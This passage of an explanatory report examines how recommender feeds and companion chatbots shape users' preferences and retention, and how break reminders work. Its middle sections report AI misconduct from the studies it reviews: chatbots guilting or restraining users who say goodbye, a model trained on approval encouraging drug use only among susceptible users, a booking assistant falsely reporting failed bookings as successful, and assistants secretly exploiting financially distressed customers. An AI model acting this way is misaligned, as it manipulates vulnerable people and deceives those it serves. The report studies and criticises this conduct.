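Judging every recommendation by Bob's original tastes would protect him, but if a user who already believed in conspiracy theories lost interest in them, the same rule would have the recommender try to win that user back. Judging by Bob's final tastes is worse, because the converted Bob approves of his own conversion. The paper compares eight such rules and finds that each either rewards unwanted influence or is impractically cautious. The most cautious rule accepts a policy only if every possible version of the user would be at least as well off as with no system at all, which in Bob's case means the recommender can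 do nothing.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence what people want and propose to limit how much. Their method starts with a baseline policy, which represents how the person's preferences would otherwise have developed. At each step t, Δₜ is the distance between the preferences expected under the new policy and those expected under the baseline. The new policy is acceptable only if

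Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃ + … ≤ B, and each Δₜ ≤ δ

where B is a budget for the total and δ a cap on the distance at any one step. The paper leaves the baseline, both limits and the measure of distance for others to choose, and it reports no experiments.

The choice of baseline can determine the outcome. The invented figures below track one person's interest in political quarrels under a company's proposed new feed and two possible baselines. Interest is measured on a scale from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.20.

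| Week | New feed | Chronological feed | Company's current feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Let B be 0.5 and δ be 0.2. Compared with the chronological feed, the new feed's gaps add up to 0.80 and the last two are over the cap, so it fails. Compared with the company's current feed, the gaps add up to only 0.15 and none is larger than 0.05, so it passes. The person's interest in quarrels has nearly tripled in both cases. If a company used its current feed as the baseline, the test would not count changes that this feed already causes, and the company could move people a little further with every new version.

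Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline without any intervention can limit manipulation but is inadequate for addiction, where the path a person is already on may be harmful. If someone's compulsive use would otherwise keep growing, a feed that helped them cut back would use up its budget by doing so. For educational systems, Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the baseline.

Kanwal and Tran present the cap as a limit on how fast preferences change, but their formula limits how far preferences can be from the baseline. With a cap of 0.2, a person's preferences could move from 0.15 above the baseline to 0.15 below it within a week without exceeding the cap. The budget depends on both the size of the gap from the baseline and how long it lasts, so a steady gap of 0.05 uses up a budget of 0.5 in ten weeks.

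Even with a good baseline, such a limit would miss clips that only make stopping harder, because preferences would stay close to the baseline.

### How far the simulations apply to real feeds

All three simulations arguably found what their designers had built in. Krueger and colleagues made interest grow with every top article, Kasirzadeh and Evans made opposing views polarize people, and Carroll, Dragan and colleagues say that they chose a set-up in which RL would act on its incentive. The simulations therefore show that a learner can find and use such an effect if it exists, but they can't show how strong the effect is in real people.

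The simulated users also lack some ordinary defenses. Kasirzadeh and Evans's readers stay for all 30 articles, whereas a real left-wing reader might close the app after a run of right-wing ones. If a recommender lost reward when people left, provoking them might lose it more reward than it gained. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model people who click less often when their opinions have moved too far from where they started. If the recommendations and their friends' opinions are far enough from their original views, these users eventually stop clicking, and the recommender loses its direct influence on them. It can still influence them through friends who keep clicking. This model conveniently assumes that people notice how far their opinions have drifted.

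There is some evidence that recommenders and chatbots can change real people. Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite studies in which changes to recommender algorithms affected users' moods, beliefs and preferences. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites work by Shen and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden aims measurably shifted people's beliefs during everyday conversations about advice, at least in the short term. None of this work shows that a recommender has learned to change people to keep them as users.

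Another objection is that the systems companies have described optimize over too short a horizon to benefit from changing users. Kuaishou's CAVE and SWIM score lists of six videos, while the provocation in the calculation above was worthwhile only if at least eight articles followed it. The objection is a good one for those two systems, but RLUR, which Kuaishou also uses, learns from return times over many sessions, so its horizon is long enough. However, RLUR only sets the weights on eight predictions, so it has little scope to steer someone toward a particular opinion.

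A short horizon is not a reliable safeguard. Clickbait is rewarded as soon as someone clicks, but reduces trust in the platform only later, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues note that avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. In the 2022 simulation, even the short-horizon policy changed users' tastes. Companies also repeatedly retrain their models and keep the versions that perform best. Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn that this could favor long-term manipulation even if each model learns only from short-term results, much as population-based training did in the 2020 experiments.

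Direct evidence from real feeds is scarce, partly because platform experiments tend to observe people only briefly, as *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) points out. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, tracked users of a major short-video platform for two months. For one week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform showed a randomly chosen group videos of celebrities urging people to go to sleep. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign.

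Luo and colleagues think the recommender had shown some people too few celebrity videos to learn that they liked them. The reminders supplied the missing data, so the recommender showed more celebrity videos. The researchers regard this as a better match with people's existing tastes. Usage records alone can't rule out that some people acquired the taste during the campaign. Under either explanation, people spent more time on the app during the hours when its reminders had encouraged them to sleep.

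## Companion chatbots that respond to a goodbye

Users of companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or romantic partner, sometimes say goodbye before they leave, whereas a feed has to infer from skips and pauses that someone is about to go. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues found that 11 to 20 percent of users said goodbye, depending on the dataset, and that on some apps more than half did after long conversations. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas calls a goodbye a "voluntary signal that you're about to leave the app" and says a company that makes money from engagement is tempted to use it.

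### What the apps replied

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp, 2025) tested six apps. A GPT language model played the user and made small talk for four exchanges. The researchers then sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, each time with a new account or a fresh conversation. Two people sorted the replies by hand into six types of manipulation.

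| Type of reply | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | An offer to show the user a new selfie | 16% |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as before | 3% |

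The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some replies fit more than one type. On five of the apps, 37.4 percent of replies were manipulative in at least one of these ways. The rate was 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.ai and 13.5 on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on mental health and produced no such replies. Including it lowers the overall rate to 31 percent.

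Some of these replies are milder than the word "manipulation" suggests. The largest group consists of replies like "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say out of politeness. Even without that group, about a quarter of the replies from the five apps would still count as manipulation. A bigger limitation is that the users were artificial. The audit shows how often the apps produce such replies after a little small talk, and real users with longer histories may get more or fewer of them.

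### How long people stayed, and why

To test whether the replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a chatbot built on GPT-4, and then told each participant to say goodbye. Jessie answered with a polite farewell or with one of five manipulative replies from the audit, and the participant could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of these replies and rated on a 100-point scale how inclined they would be to quit the app.

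| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Further messages | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer. The paper's headline figure, a 14-fold increase in engagement, is based on the number of messages people sent after the fear-of-missing-out reply ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"). The increase is so large partly because people who got a polite farewell sent almost no further messages. The same reply added a little over 80 seconds to the conversation. Participants were paid and had been told to say goodbye, so the experiment can't show how many people would put off sleep or work because of such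 a reply.

Participants later rated what they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint of one more thing. Anger helped explain the extra messages after all five replies but not the extra time, which suggests that some people wrote back to object and then left. Neither guilt nor the expectation of enjoying more conversation explained the effect. These explanations are less certain than the effect itself because they rely on people's memories of their feelings. Another experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. It raised curiosity from about 50 to 68 points in the shorter conversations and left expected enjoyment almost unchanged.

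The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In 75 percent of them, the participant said again that they wanted to leave, and in 43 percent they replied politely. One person whose chatbot had just "grabbed" them by the arm offered to talk again after eight in the evening. The researchers did not ask participants whether they were glad to have stayed, and some may have liked hearing what else the chatbot had to say.

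Restraint and emotional neglect made readers much more inclined to quit the app, while the hint, which had kept people longest, had no significant effect. Together, these results would give a company a reason to drop the two crude pleas and keep the subtle hint. However, the second experiment measured only intentions toward a fictional app. Some readers may also have found its ordinary farewell, "Okay. That's all for now", cold, and a warmer one might have made the hint look worse.

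### Leaving after months together

A 15-minute conversation with a stranger is a poor test of guilt, as the researchers expected. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with chatbots as young adults. Most of them also shared parts of their conversations. The relationships had lasted from one month to two years.

One woman had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but the farewell conversation made her wonder whether she should. Another kept assuring her companion that she loved him, because he kept asking. A third tried to break up with a possessive character on Character.ai, which replied that it would kill itself if she left. This frightened her even though she knew it wasn't a person. These people felt responsible for the chatbot in a way that Jessie's users did not. The sample was sixteen volunteers, some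 of whom had posted publicly about their relationships, so it can't show how common this is. Several of them valued their companions. When the first woman told Replika she wanted to go out and meet people, it encouraged her to, and added that it would always be there for her.

### Where such replies come from

De Freitas and colleagues observed the replies and their effects, but they leave open whether the replies come from training toward a goal, developers' instructions, or side effects of fine-tuning. The replies may also come from how the characters were written. The audit used popular characters on three of the apps, and a possessive one may refuse to let the user go because its creator described it as possessive. The character that threatened suicide was a user's version of a mentally ill man from a book.

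Chai, one of the audited companies, has described training its chatbot for longer conversations. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) explains that the chatbot wrote several candidate replies, typically four, and sent the one that a second model scored highest. The second model was trained on millions of conversations to predict whether the user would keep talking. Its training labels counted the last reply or two before a user left as failures, much as Alibaba's exit model attributed an exit to the last batch of products. With such labels, a reply of "good night" tends to count as a failure, while a plea that gets two more messages from the user can count as a success.

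Chai also tried a model that predicted whether users would ask for a different reply, which is a sign of dissatisfaction. Over 30 days, the model that predicted only whether people would keep talking lengthened conversations by 23.6 percent and raised retention by 12.1 percent. The model that predicted only dissatisfaction lengthened conversations less, by 3.6 percent, but raised retention more, by 24.7 percent. Combining the two predictions raised retention the most, by 30.3 percent.

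The comparison between apps does not support the idea that this kind of training produces the pleas. Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that made them, though its system may have changed in the two years before the audit.

### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a more direct test. The researchers started with a small language model that its makers had already trained to behave safely. The model talked to simulated users, and another language model gave each user's thumbs up or thumbs down. Training then made the approved replies more likely, and the researchers repeated the cycle with the updated model. The reward was approval, so the experiment doesn't directly concern users who want to leave.

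In one setting, users confided in the chatbot about a temptation such as drug use. When every user approved of encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to give it. In another setting, a booking assistant learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded.

The researchers then made only 2 percent of the users in the first setting susceptible, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage drug use among those users while still giving the others sensible advice. Encouraging everyone would have put off the other 98 percent, but each user's background contained clues to which kind they were, so the model could please both groups. It still treated the two groups differently when the background didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

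Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original. An audit of goodbyes could similarly miss a companion app that pleads only with lonely users to stay, if the audit's 200 conversations were all cheerful small talk.

The remedies only partly worked. Mixing in examples of safe behavior had little effect on the harmful encouragement, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. The booking assistant stopped making false claims about failed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking at all.

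Williams and colleagues built the susceptible users' approval into the simulation, so the result shows what a model can learn from such people but doesn't measure how many there are. A ChatGPT update that OpenAI released in April 2025 provides some evidence from a real product. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, and the chatbot became so flattering that the company withdrew the update. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI concluded that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. However, the company had made several changes at once and didn't report that the chatbot singled out susceptible users.

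Optimizing for audience approval can have similar effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimized models to win over simulated social media audiences. Engagement rose by 7.5 percent and disinformation by 188.6 percent, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

A chatbot can also exploit susceptible users without any such training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models act as a company's customer assistant. They recorded which of two options each model recommended, then secretly instructed it to promote the other. In one case, a customer who was very short of money asked an airline's assistant whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model always recommended the refund without the instruction, but once instructed, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight finances as the reason.

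Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or lack of money against them in this way. The researchers compared customers who mentioned a difficulty with customers who said the opposite. Among nine openly available models, the hidden instruction increased exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for people short of money than for people with plenty, and by 6.7 points more for anxious people than for calm ones. Having nobody to talk to, perhaps the most relevant difficulty for companion apps, made no difference. The model GPT-6.1 Sol almost never followed the instruction.

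One sentence from a company can therefore be enough. Its influence is also hard to trace. When the instruction told the assistant to hide its goal, detection software trained on open sales instructions did little better than chance at telling whether a push came from the company. Someone who has only the transcript of a goodbye has the same difficulty telling whether the company was behind the chatbot's reply.

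### Whether it matters that the plea is visible

A user can read a chatbot's plea to stay, but when a feed picks a clip because the user's interest is fading, the user sees only that clip and can't compare it with the one that would otherwise have come next.

People have some protection because they can see the plea. After the first experiment with Jessie, a participant posted a screenshot on Reddit, where others compared the chatbot to possessive former partners. Outside researchers could document the practice with 200 goodbyes per app, whereas finding its equivalent in a feed would probably require the company's own records. According to the summary of De Freitas's August 2026 talk for the HBS AI Institute's webinar series *The Prompt*, curiosity is less effective at keeping people when they perceive an intent to manipulate them.

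Users can see the words of a chatbot's plea to stay without seeing its purpose, so the plea can be covert, as some definitions of manipulation require, even in an open conversation. A plea can also pressure people by making it seem rude to leave, which a change in a feed's ranking cannot do. And it comes after the user has said they want to go. Someone who skips several clips may be happy to stay for a better one, and that ambiguity can excuse a feed that misreads the skips, but it can't excuse a chatbot that answers "good night" with "No, you're not going".

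Visibility therefore makes the practice easier to resist and expose, but it doesn't make any single plea more acceptable. It also protects people least against the subtlest version. Among participants who kept writing, a third of those whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm reacted with discomfort or protest, compared with 4 percent of those told there was one more thing.

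## Recommenders that suggest a break

A system that can predict when someone is losing interest could use the prediction to suggest that they stop. Many apps already interrupt long sessions with a reminder to take a break, but these reminders usually rely on a timer the user has to set. Researchers have looked for better ways to decide how often to interrupt each person and compared different kinds of interruption.

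### A learned schedule of breaks

Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, present an algorithm that decides how often a recommender should show a user a break prompt instead of an item. Their model gives each user two hidden states. One is the rate of use, λ (lambda), which is how often the user asks for content. The other is interest, z, which lies between 0 and 1. The two affect each other:

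rate of change of λ = −αλ + βzλ(1 − p)

rate of change of z = γz(1 − z) − δzλ(1 − p)

α is the rate at which use fades on its own, and β is how strongly good recommendations increase it. γ sets how fast interest recovers, and δ sets how much of it each request uses up. The share of requests that bring a break prompt is p. A prompt neither encourages use nor drains interest, so both effects are multiplied by 1 − p.

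These are Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists apply to predators and prey such as foxes and rabbits. Foxes multiply while rabbits are plentiful, eat most of them and then starve, which lets the rabbits recover. In the model, use corresponds to the foxes and interest to the rabbits, so use stays high for a while after interest has run low and then drops sharply. A system that waited for use to fall would therefore suggest a break too late.

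The swings get smaller over time, and both quantities settle at the values where neither changes:

z = α / (β(1 − p))

λ = γ(1 − z) / (δ(1 − p))

The rate of use is highest when p = 1 − 2α/β, or when p = 0 if that number is negative. Breaks therefore raise the rate only for users whose β is more than twice their α, and the people who like the recommendations most get the most prompts. The table applies the formulas to three invented users who would give every item the same rating, and takes its other settings from the paper's simulations.

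| User's rating of every item | Best share of prompts | Requests without breaks | Requests with breaks | Items seen without breaks | Items seen with breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 out of 5 | 0% | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 4 out of 5 | 19% | 11.9 | 12.3 | 11.9 | 10.0 |
| 5 out of 5 | 48% | 14.8 | 19.2 | 14.8 | 10.0 |

The last two columns follow from the equations, although the paper doesn't discuss them. Saig and Rosenfeld define engagement as the number of requests, including those that return only a break prompt. By that measure, breaks increase the third user's engagement by 30 percent, but the user sees about a third fewer items. In this model, every increase in p reduces the number of items seen in the long run, so a company that earned money from each item seen would earn the most with no breaks.

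The algorithm uses small trials to find the best break rate, p, for each user. In the main experiment, it tested break rates of 5, 10 and 15 percent on about 500 simulated users each, alongside a larger group that had no breaks. It used the data from each group to learn how to predict a user's rate of use from their tastes. For a new user, it makes one prediction per break rate, fits the model's curve to these points and picks the p at the top of the curve.

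Two points are enough if the predictions are accurate. Suppose a user is predicted to make 14.8 requests without breaks and 15.8 when a tenth of requests bring a prompt. These figures imply that α/β is 0.26, so the best p is 48 percent. That is far above any rate in the trials, and in the experiments estimates became less reliable above about 30 percent.

The resulting schedule shows prompts at random with the chosen probability, regardless of how fresh or tired the user is at the moment.

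Saig and Rosenfeld tested the algorithm on simulated users with tastes based on real film ratings from MovieLens. It increased requests by 5.98 percent compared with no breaks. It also beat a simpler rule, which paused recommendations whenever recent use passed a fixed threshold, by 5.74 percent, even though the researchers had chosen the best threshold for that rule after seeing the results. With a slightly lower threshold, the simpler rule's breaks reduced engagement. A version of the algorithm that updated each user's p once, using new ratings, increased requests by 6.35 percent over no breaks. Book ratings from Goodreads gave similar results.

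These users followed a step-by-step version of the model's own equations, which favors the algorithm. They also couldn't dismiss a prompt and carry on, which people can do in most apps.

### Breaks that are meant to bring people back

The algorithm chooses breaks to increase future use, so each break is a retention intervention. This needn't be a problem, because someone who stops before getting tired of an app and later returns to enjoy it has gained from the break, whatever the company's motive. Saig and Rosenfeld argue that a platform has to look after its users' well-being to keep them in the long term.

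The motive matters when the user's interests differ from the company's. If someone scrolls for two hours every night and regrets it but always comes back, the algorithm suggests no breaks unless they would make that person's requests more frequent. Saig and Rosenfeld tested the algorithm on simulated users who responded only to item quality and never tired. It learned to give them no breaks, which the paper describes as "safe" because the algorithm doesn't interrupt people needlessly. But here a break counts as needless if it doesn't increase engagement, even if the user would have liked one.

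The objective also can't accommodate people who want to use an app less, as many participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment did. For them, a schedule that produced more visits would be a failure. Saig and Rosenfeld warn that someone could use timed breaks "nefariously", to create varying rewards that foster addictive habits. Luo and colleagues' study of celebrity bedtime reminders shows that an interruption can increase use even when its message is to stop.

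A company could check whether its breaks serve users by asking them in advance how often they want to be interrupted and comparing their answers with the schedule the recommender learned. If the recommender interrupted them much less often than they had asked, part of the gain in engagement would come from ignoring their wishes.

### A pop-up, black spots and vibration

For a break to help, people also have to take it. *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of interrupting people while they scrolled. The seven-day study included 104 people from the United States and Britain, with an average age of 37, who used their own Android phones. An app tracked their scrolling on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube Shorts. After 15 minutes of continuous scrolling, it started one of the three interventions at random.

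One intervention was a dismissible pop-up that suggested a break. The other two used friction, small obstacles that make an activity harder to continue, and grew stronger over three and a half minutes. In the visual version, semi-transparent black spots gradually covered the screen, most of them in the last 30 seconds. In the haptic version, the phone vibrated every five seconds at first, then harder and more often until the vibration was continuous. When people stopped scrolling, they answered questions about the intervention and their situation.

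The analysis covers 1,294 interruptions. The table gives the median and average times until people stopped, and their average rating of each intervention from 0 to 1. The rating combines usefulness, satisfaction, fit with the person's goals, sense of control and lack of resentment.

| Intervention | Median time to stop | Average time to stop | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 7 seconds | 2 min 2 s | 0.48 |
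| Vibration | 28 seconds | 1 min 31 s | 0.42 |
| Black spots | 56 seconds | 1 min 42 s | 0.39 |

The pop-up had by far the shortest median time to stopping but the longest average. Half the time, people stopped within seven seconds of seeing it, but some of the others continued for a long time, which raised the average. This makes sense because the pop-up appears once and has no further effect after the user dismisses it. In a statistical analysis of the first three and a half minutes, people stopped more slowly with the spots than with the pop-up. The difference between the pop-up and vibration was less certain.

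The study had no sessions without an intervention, so it can't show how much scrolling any of the three prevented. Some people would have stopped soon after 15 minutes anyway. Participants also earned about 60 cents for each questionnaire, which appeared only when they stopped. This gave them a reason to stop once they noticed an intervention, and a pop-up is easier to notice than a few faint spots.

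Of the three interventions, the pop-up had the shortest median stopping time and was also rated the most acceptable. Meinhardt and colleagues nevertheless describe a trade-off in which quick interruptions frustrate people and gentler ones take longer to work. They base this on how ratings varied with the time people took to stop. Ratings of the pop-up were noticeably lower among people who took more than about a minute, while ratings of the spots fell noticeably only among those who took more than about 2 minutes 43 seconds.

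This is weak evidence for a trade-off. The researchers collected each rating once, after the person had stopped, so the decline is a difference between sessions and doesn't show that anyone grew more annoyed. People who ignore a pop-up for two minutes may do so because they never found it useful. The pop-up's high ratings are also uncertain, because it resembled reminders participants already knew from TikTok and Instagram, while the other two were new to them.

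Context made little difference to which intervention worked best. The researchers asked people about their mood, stress and sleepiness, and whether they were at home, alone, at leisure or multitasking. Only sleepiness showed a possible effect. Alert people stopped sooner with the pop-up than with the spots, while sleepy people responded about equally to both. But almost 90 percent of the answers came from people at home, so the study was unlikely to detect any effect of being elsewhere.

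Personal traits mattered more. People with low self-control stopped sooner with the pop-up than with vibration, but the two worked about equally well for people with high self-control. More impulsive people also rated the spots lower than the pop-up. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that people who struggle to stop need an explicit signal, but the pop-up's advantage over vibration in stopping time was largest among the least impulsive people, which suggests the opposite. The findings on impulsivity also weakened when the researchers included participants who had not experienced all three interventions.

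An explicit signal can be a cue rather than an instruction. In *Seeing Your Mindless Face*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 84 people watch short videos in a laboratory, using an app that interrupted them at intervals with their live camera image, a selfie, their name or a black screen. They report that the cues about the self broke up mindless viewing and helped people stop voluntarily.

If different people need different interruptions, an app could automatically choose one for each user. Meinhardt and colleagues point to research that inferred impulsivity from phone records such as call logs and charging habits. They warn that such inferences could also enable surveillance. A company that knew which users found it hardest to stop could give them clearer reminders or choose videos to keep them watching.

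### Reminders on Instagram and ChatGPT

Instagram's Take a Break feature shows why it matters whether a reminder is on by default. When the feature launched in December 2021, users had to turn it on themselves. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, reported in *Raising the Standard for Protecting Teens and Supporting Parents Online* (2021) that more than 90 percent of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on, but he did not say what share of teenagers had set them.

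That share came out in August 2026, at a trial in which four American states accused Instagram's owner, Meta, of misleading the public about harm to children. According to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026), an internal document showed that at one point only 1.8 percent of teenagers used the feature. The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default* reports a lower figure from George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's well-being team. His team found that fewer than 0.165 percent of teenage users had turned the tool on and then taken the break. If the two figures cover the same period, only about one in eleven of those who used the feature took a break.

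Meta's lawyer replied that even this small share amounted to hundreds of thousands of teenagers. He also got Volichenko to agree that the tool wouldn't suit everyone, because someone who opens the app many times a day for short visits may have a problem and never see a reminder.

Volichenko's team had proposed turning the feature on automatically for younger teenagers, but management refused. *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Volichenko's testimony that "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable", meaning the measures of how long and how often people use Meta's products. SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* adds that Volichenko expected default safety features to have a "notable negative impact" on engagement. Managers therefore seem to have believed that reminders would reduce use if enough people received them. In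 Saig and Rosenfeld's model, well-timed breaks increase requests but could still reduce time spent, which also concerned Instagram's managers.

In late 2024, Meta introduced accounts for teenagers, with the reminders on by default. A settlement that effectively ended the trial requires them after every 15 minutes, according to Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*. Mosseri told the court that the pop-ups "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped". The figures from the trial mostly concern uptake and don't show how much the reminders reduced teenagers' time on Instagram.

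Chatbot makers have begun to offer reminders too. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would suggest breaks during long sessions. Users see a question about whether this is a good time for a break, with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The reminders were on by default. The announcement gives no data on how many people stop when they see one. It describes time spent as a poor measure of success and treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. By that measure, as in Saig and Rosenfeld's model, a break that brings someone back counts as a success.

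Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that OpenAI's safety researchers had suggested break reminders months earlier. The suggestion came out of research that included a month-long study of 981 people, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Some employees thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company set the suggestion aside until reports emerged of severe effects on some users. The finding doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, since people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more. It also doesn't show that a reminder would have helped them.

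### Who should have to turn a reminder on

Critics argue that optional tools make users responsible for a problem that the app's design helps to create. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told the court that Take a Break was "designed to fail", because most people never change the setting and those who do can snooze the reminder. The Next Web reports that Béjar compared the feature to an airbag that you have to switch on every time you get into a car.

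Defenders reply that optional tools respect people's choices. Mosseri wrote that Take a Break would "empower people to make informed decisions" about their time. He quoted Anne Collier of The Net Safety Collaborative, who welcomed it because she considers agency vital to teenagers' well-being. There is also a practical argument for leaving people in control. Meinhardt and colleagues cite studies in which people dismissed timers and abandoned apps that locked them out because they felt too controlled.

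These are good reasons to let people turn reminders off, but they don't explain why reminders should be off to begin with. Users can turn them on or off whichever default the company chooses, and the reason Volichenko's team heard for the refusal was about the company's metrics. If reminders were on by default, though, many people who are content with how much they use their phones would find a prompt every 15 minutes a nuisance.

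Because defaults have such a strong effect, it is also hard to tell what users want. Many teenagers may never have found the Take a Break setting, so its low uptake doesn't show that they preferred to scroll without interruption. In 2025, Meta said that 97 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds kept the default restrictions on their accounts, but users under 16 need a parent's permission to turn them off, so those who kept them may not have wanted them.

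An app could instead ask each person whether they want reminders, and how often, with no answer preselected. Allcott and colleagues did something similar with time limits in their surveys, but their participants were adults who had volunteered for a study, and teenagers might respond differently.

Even users who choose to get break reminders still have to make themselves stop watching, which is the difficult part. When a reminder appears, the feed is still ranking videos by how likely they are to keep the user watching, and if the user dismisses the reminder, the next video comes from the same ranking. A feed could help more by giving less weight to predicted watch time once a session passes the length the user chose.

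## Return visits and survey answers as measures of value

A feed trained on watch time can learn to keep people watching when they would rather leave. One remedy is to train it on something closer to what people value, and companies and researchers have mainly tried return visits and survey answers. Kuaishou's RLUR already rewards quick returns. A more ambitious proposal uses the timing of returns to infer which content people found worth coming back for.

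### Inferring value from the timing of returns

In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta borrow Kleinberg and colleagues' split between an impulsive and a deliberate self, which psychologists call System 1 and System 2. In the earlier model, the user either kept opening the app or quit for good. In the newer one, how often the user returns depends on what earlier sessions were like. Its central assumption is that valuable sessions keep bringing people back for a long time, while the pull of an impulsive session fades quickly because people get bored.

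The model is a Hawkes process, which seismologists also use for aftershocks. Each event makes further events more likely for a while, and then the effect fades. The events here are visits, and at any moment the rate of new visits is

μ + the sum, over all earlier visits, of a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s)

where μ is the rate at which the user would open the app anyway and s is the time since the earlier visit. The average number of further visits that a session directly prompts is a₁ through impulse and a₂ through value, and both depend on what the user saw. The numbers b₁ and b₂ set how fast each effect fades, with b₁ the larger.

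The table compares two invented sessions. It uses the fading rates from the paper's simulations, 4 and 1, and measures time in days.

| Session | a₁ | a₂ | Extra visits per day, just afterwards | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly impulse | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.70 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Mostly value | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The impulsive session and the valuable session each directly prompt half a visit on average, so we can distinguish them by when users return, but not by how many returns there are. The impulsive session has the stronger effect for about the first eleven hours, and the valuable one has the stronger effect after that. A reward for quick returns, like RLUR's, would favor the impulsive session.

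Agarwal and colleagues prove that if a user follows this model, only one combination of tastes, fading rates and μ fits the pattern of visits, and that a standard statistical method converges to it as the data grow. The proof requires the two effects to fade at different rates and the content to vary enough to reveal the user's response to every kind. It also requires some stretch of time in which the user would see the same items no matter when they arrived. Finally, what the feed shows must not depend on when the user visited before. Many real feeds would break this last condition, for instance by showing their most gripping videos to someone who has been away for a week.

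The researchers tested the method only on simulated users who behaved according to the model. It recovered what users valued and what tempted them when the fading rates were far enough apart, but its estimates of both were very poor when the rates were equal. Ranking by estimated value gave users as much value as the simulation allowed. Ranking by value and temptation combined, which stood in for engagement, gave them only about half as much once the two were even slightly opposed.

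In the test of fading rates, each estimate used about a million visits by one simulated user. A real person who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many. The researchers suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, which would help if those people also had the same reasons for coming back.

### Two users who return equally often

Habit also brings people back, and it can be slow to fade. After Allcott and colleagues stopped paying people to use social media less, the earlier weeks of low use still affected how much those people used it. In the return model, an effect that outlasts a passing impulse counts as value, so a lasting habit does too.

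Suppose Ana and Ben would each open a video app once a day regardless of what they last saw there. Each session also prompts, on average, 0.1 further visits through the fast-fading effect and 0.4 through the slow-fading one. Those visits prompt others, so each person averages 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 visits a day. Ana comes back because she has cooked something from the last video and wants another recipe. Ben comes back to follow a long-running feud between two celebrities. He has got used to checking it on the bus and in bed, and most nights he wishes he had read his book instead.

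| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per week | 14 | 14 |
| Later visits prompted by the slow effect (a₂) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Visits the person is glad of | 12 | 3 |
| Visits the person regrets | 2 | 11 |

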